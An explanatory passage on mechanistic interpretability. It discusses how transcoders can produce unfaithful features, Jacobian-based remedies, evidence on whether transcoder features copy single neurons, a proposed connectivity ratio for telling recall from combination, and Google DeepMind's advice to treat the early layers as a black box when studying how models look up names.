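Olah built a small example in which a transcoder makes it look as if the model has memorised an input when it hasn't. The model outputs the absolute value of each input number. Olah trained transcoders on random inputs, except that 5% of the inputs were the same point, with 1 in the first three positions and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the model treats it like any other input.

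This happens because training penalizes active features. The correct solution uses three features at this point, one for each non-zero number, while a dedicated feature gives the same output alone. The two solutions give different outputs near the point. For example, suppose the dedicated feature adds the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result to all three positions. For the input (1, 1, 1), it gives the correct output. For (0.9, 1, 1), it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), while the model gives (0.9, 1, 1).

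Famous names are similarly repeated data. "Michael Jordan" appears many times in ordinary text, so a transcoder trained on that text could use fewer active features by having one for him, even if the model identifies him through neurons shared among many names. A feature that cleanly represents one entity is therefore weak evidence that the model has a step specific to that entity.

Olah's proposed remedy uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the true model, each output depends only on its own input, but with the dedicated feature, each of the three outputs depends on all three inputs. When Olah penalised the difference between the two Jacobians during training, the false feature disappeared. Olah does not recommend matching the Jacobians exactly for real models, because superposition adds small terms that aren't worth modelling.

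Another option is to decompose the model's weights instead of its activations, since the weights contain the mechanism. But Olah points out that many sets of weights compute the same function. For example, reordering the neurons, or doubling a ReLU neuron's input weights and halving its output weights, leaves the function unchanged. Weights also don't show which neurons are active together on real text. The Jacobian avoids both problems. For a ReLU layer, it is a sum of one matrix per active neuron, the outer product of that neuron's output and input weights.

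Cross-layer transcoders can also leave out steps that the original network performs. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests this on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer computes the two XORs and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without using any second-layer features. It had learned a lookup table that mapped the inputs directly to the output.

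The usual sparsity penalty encourages a cross-layer transcoder to use one feature that writes to several layers instead of a separate feature in each. The penalty depends on the length of a feature's combined output vector, and writing equally strongly to four layers makes that vector only twice as long as writing to one. Four separate features would incur four times the penalty of one. This matters for names because hash and lookup is a two-step process. Even if Pythia hashed names first and looked them up afterwards, a cross-layer transcoder might show a single step from "Michael" and "Jordan" to "basketball".

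Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, checked how closely the features of 13 openly available transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models match the underlying layers. Many features were near-copies of single neurons, with similar input and output weights. These copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations in the late layers of most of the Gemma transcoders, but almost none in the early layers of Gemma 3 4B.

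The copies of neurons were also more consistent across training runs. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, in a dictionary of 32,000 features, those with a close match in a second training run made up 29.6% of activations, and copies of neurons accounted for 23.3 of those percentage points. The other features mostly changed from run to run and did not match the MLP's Jacobian.

The features needed for name lookup are the hardest to verify in this way. Shabalin and Piotrowski took 1,500 two-word phrases and found the best transcoder feature and the best neuron for each. For 75.6% of phrases, the text that activated the transcoder feature most strongly contained the phrase. The figure for neurons was close to zero, although the best neurons separated text with the phrase from text without it almost perfectly (average AUC 0.988).

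Superposition would explain this result, since Gurnee and colleagues needed three neurons to pick out "social security". The entity cells in Qwen2.5-7B, early neurons tied to single names, may be exceptions. The result could also arise as in Olah's example, since common phrases are repeated data. To distinguish the explanations, researchers could train several transcoders on the same early layer and check whether the same name features appear each time, and whether the transcoders' Jacobians match the layer's at the last token of those names.

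### Recall or combination?

Beckmann argues that feature combination alone does not describe what a network does in cases like Michael Jordan's. In feature combination, the weights detect many inputs and produce one output, as when "Michael" and "Jordan" produce "is Michael Jordan". In what Beckmann calls feature recall, one input brings up many outputs stored in the weights, as when "is Michael Jordan" brings up his sport and his team.

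Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, count such links between features as a form of understanding, one level below finding a principle that connects many facts. By that standard, a lookup table of athletes' sports could qualify as the lower level of understanding but not the higher.

Any matrix multiplication fits both descriptions, as Beckmann acknowledges. To turn the distinction into something measurable, Beckmann proposes a connectivity ratio for each output feature $k$:

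$$CR_k = \frac{\max_i |w_{ik}|}{\sum_i |w_{ik}|}$$

Here $w_{ik}$ is the weight from input feature $i$ to output feature $k$. A ratio near 1 means one input dominates, which would indicate recall, and a ratio near 0 would indicate combination. Beckmann has not tested the ratio on a trained model.

The simple version seems to give the wrong answer for athletes. Suppose "is Michael Jordan" receives equal weights from "Michael" and "Jordan", and "plays basketball" receives equal weights from 500 individual players.

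| Output feature | Intended reading | Ratio from weights | Ratio from active inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| "is Michael Jordan" | combination | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "plays basketball" | recall | 0.002 | 1 |

The ratio for "plays basketball" is tiny because many players share the sport, even though only one of them is present at a time. Beckmann also mentions a variant that scales the weights by the activations on a given input, which puts the two features in the intended order. Both versions need a transcoder or similar tool to find the features first, so their results would include any features that are artifacts of that tool.

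### Treating the early layers as a black box

Google DeepMind recommends treating the early layers as a black box. Researchers would then treat them like the table of single-token embeddings, taking the output as given and studying how later layers use it.

The team gives two reasons. It expects most of the computation that matters for practical questions to happen in the middle and late layers. It also argues that little is lost for names, because the early layers depend only weakly on the text before a name and so can do little there except add facts. The comparison with an embedding table works only because the inputs are names of known entities. Calling an entire language model a lookup table from strings to outputs would not help anyone understand it.

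The study by Ferrando and colleagues, who include Nanda and Rajamanoharan, the researchers who did most of the Pythia work, illustrates this advice. The study finds a direction in the vector at the end of a name and shows how it affects later heads, but doesn't explain how the early MLP layers produced that direction.

The main risk is that a fact goes unnoticed. The team suggests measuring how much worse predictions get when only the known facts remain, but this check is weak for rare facts. Suppose a missing fact matters at one token in a million and raises the loss there by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.000005, which nobody would notice, even if the fact were important in the one situation where the model used it. Error nodes leave a similar gap in circuit tracing.

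In a later comment on the project, Nanda wrote that facts of this kind are probably "cursed" as a target for neuron-level work and that the field should pursue other approaches, such as transcoders. After six to seven months of full-time work, the Google DeepMind team had counted its failure as evidence, though not proof, that a model can't be fully reverse-engineered. The team also invited others to find a practical question that researchers can't answer without understanding this kind of tightly packed computation.
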